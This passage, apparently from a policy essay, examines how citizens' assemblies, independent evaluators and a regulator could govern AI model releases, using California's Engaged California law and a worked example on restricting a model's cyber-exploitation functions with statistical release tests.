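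By December 2026 California had given public deliberation a basis in law. CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) records an act of 19 September that establishes Engaged California, the state's digital democracy programme, within a state office from 1 January 2027. The act says nothing specific about AI. Two leaders of the legislature and one state secretary may choose topics, but only ones the state could reasonably act on. Outside organisations that help pay for a deliberation may not choose its topic or take part in it. The office must report each year whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped, but no agency has to implement them.

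The programme had already consulted the public about AI, and more than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. An executive order directed state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable" (quoted in Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, *California wants to hear from you*, 2026), but the themes are so broad that an agency could do almost anything and claim to have followed them.

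The table compares Landemore's and Frazier's proposals with the Californian law.

| Condition | Landemore's consultation | Frazier's council | Engaged California from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Only if governments agree to give one | A federal purchasing rule | State law, but each topic normally needs funding |
| Agenda | Open questions about AI | Selects from constitutions that others submit, and may later amend them | Legislative leaders or a state secretary choose the topic |
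| Independent briefings | No, in the first stage | Partly, since industry helps to write them | Funders may not take part |
| Public answer | Depends on governments | Unnecessary, since the choice takes effect | Yearly report on what the state implemented |
| Consequence | Loss of reputation and perhaps of cooperation | Loss of federal contracts | None |

Frazier's council has the strongest consequence, but it deals with the wrong document for a release decision. California's programme could consider a release criterion, but the state could then ignore the answer. According to the summary of *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, contributors Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can produce engagement without real influence unless they are well designed and have institutional commitment.

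### Speed and secrecy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time between changes of the leading model was about seven weeks. Assemblies take months, and even California's mostly online exercise took about 23 weeks. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) lists 7 May as the opening date and 2 July as the end of public input. Small-group discussions followed, and the governor announced the report on 13 October. The lead could have changed about three times in that period. A panel that met to judge a single model would probably reach its verdict after a competitor had overtaken it.

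Standing rules avoid most of this problem. At Epoch's rate, a rule that lasted two years would cover about 15 changes of the leading model, and the members could take as long as they needed to write it. The rule would work best if it limited outcomes, as Frazier recommends for AI laws in general, rather than technical features such as a model's size. For example, a rule limiting how much a model can help someone attack a hospital would still make sense when models are ten times larger.

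A rule can still fail when a model does something nobody foresaw. Frazier would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation reconvene his council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. A release rule needs a stricter fallback, because a dangerous model could be on sale before the members met. If evaluators find a dangerous ability the rule doesn't cover, the strictest existing category could apply until the assembly has considered it.

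Secrecy is also easier to manage when the assembly sets rules in advance. Its members need to know that a model could shut down a hospital's computers and how long the hospital would take to recover, but not which software flaw the attack would use. They may need more detail when they later review what a developer did. In that case, independent evaluators could examine and summarise the secret material, while a few members read the original under a duty of confidentiality to check that the summary was fair. Developers will be tempted to describe embarrassing evidence as dangerous, so the regulator should decide what stays secret. It should also publish a list of the kinds of evidence it withheld, though the public would still have to take some findings on trust.

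### Organisers and borders

Whoever runs an assembly can steer it, as the Belgian organisers did when they changed the speakers. California's ban on funders limits one kind of influence, but a developer that contributed no money could still supply many of the witnesses. The officials who choose topics might also avoid an awkward one, such as whether a large local employer should be selling its newest model at all. Under a signature rule like Frazier's, 100,000 residents could put a question to the assembly, so officials would no longer have sole control of the agenda.

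It would also help if one body chose the question and another chose the witnesses. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails. This is a reason to let an independent advisory group choose the witnesses. The group will have its own blind spots, so the lay members should also be able to call people it left out.

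Organisers can also exclude people by how they define the public. California planned to select a group reflective of the state's workforce for its live discussions on AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). That was a sensible choice for a discussion about jobs, but it would be a poor one for a rule on cyberattacks, since retired people depend on hospitals at least as much as workers do.

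The hardest objection to answer concerns national reach. If a developer switches off a dangerous function only for Californians, an attacker in Nevada or another country can still use it against them. To protect anyone, the rule would have to apply to the developer's customers everywhere. California is home to several leading developers, but a federal law or a court might stop it from regulating them so widely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may act sooner than Congress. They report that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November's elections, but they say it is unclear what Congress will do.

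People abroad also have no seat in a national assembly. The members could hear foreign witnesses and count a death abroad the same as one at home, which would give people in other countries protection and a limited hearing, but not a vote. Assemblies in several countries could consider the same question and publish their answers, so that regulators could see where a common rule was possible. Developers might then face the same limit in each of those markets, though a country that didn't adopt the rule could still allow what the others forbade.

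### A worked example with cyber functions

OpenAI alone decided who could use GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions. An assembly, independent evaluators and a regulator could divide that decision between them. California already has plans for some of the necessary powers. In November 2026 the governor released recommendations based on an executive order. According to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) and the supporters it quotes, they include minimum safety standards set by the state, independent verification, evaluators embedded in the companies and emergency shutdowns. These are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he intends to move quickly with the legislature from January. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers.

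The procedure would begin with a law that gives an assembly its question and a regulator the power to block releases. The assembly's 100 members have to decide who may use a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The answer could be nobody, every subscriber or some group in between. They hear from hospital security staff, researchers who look for flaws in order to fix them, victims of past attacks and developers. Suppose they agree on these rules for the next two years:

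- Only vetted organisations that defend critical systems may use the functions, and the developer must keep records of what they do.
- The public version may give forbidden help in no more than one in 1,000 attempts by skilled testers.
- A version that exceeds this limit must have no more than a 1% chance of passing the test. Doubtful answers count as failures.
- If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer has to wait.

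Statisticians then design a test that meets these requirements. For example, they could make 6,640 attempts to get forbidden help from each version and pass any version that gives it no more than once. Before accepting this test, the members should hear that it would wrongly reject a version about 14% of the time even if that version gives forbidden help only once in 10,000 attempts.

The evaluators run the test and find one clear failure and two doubtful answers. The assembly decided that doubtful answers count as failures, so the public version has three failures and doesn't pass. It would have passed if the assembly had decided to ignore doubtful answers, so the members' judgment determines the result even though they have never seen the model. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and real attackers may use methods the testers didn't think of, so the evaluators should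 also report which kinds of attack they couldn't test.

The regulator blocks the public version but allows vetted organisations to use the restricted one. The developer may improve its filters and apply again. Repeated tests create a loophole, because a version right at the limit has about a 1% chance of passing each test but a nearly 10% chance of passing at least one in ten. The regulator should require evidence of a real improvement before each new test, and a longer test if the developer keeps failing.

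The regulator also needs some freedom in an emergency. For example, hospitals outside the vetted group might need the model to repair a flaw that criminals are exploiting. The regulator could then allow wider access, but it would have to publish its reasons at once, and the exception would end after 30 days unless the legislature renewed it.

After a year the assembly meets again. Half of its members are newly drawn and have no reason to defend the rules, while the rest remember why they chose them. Investigators independent of the developer and the regulator report on what happened. They might find that vetted users had repaired 900 flaws, that 60 small hospitals had failed the vetting because they employ no security staff, and that the regulator had made two exceptions. The members could then admit security firms that work for small hospitals and ask the regulator to justify the second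 exception. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends this kind of later review.

The members should be careful about what they conclude from a first year without a serious attack. Such a year would be 95% likely if the rules left a 5% annual chance of an attack, and still 80% likely if they left a 20% chance, which the same members might find unacceptable.
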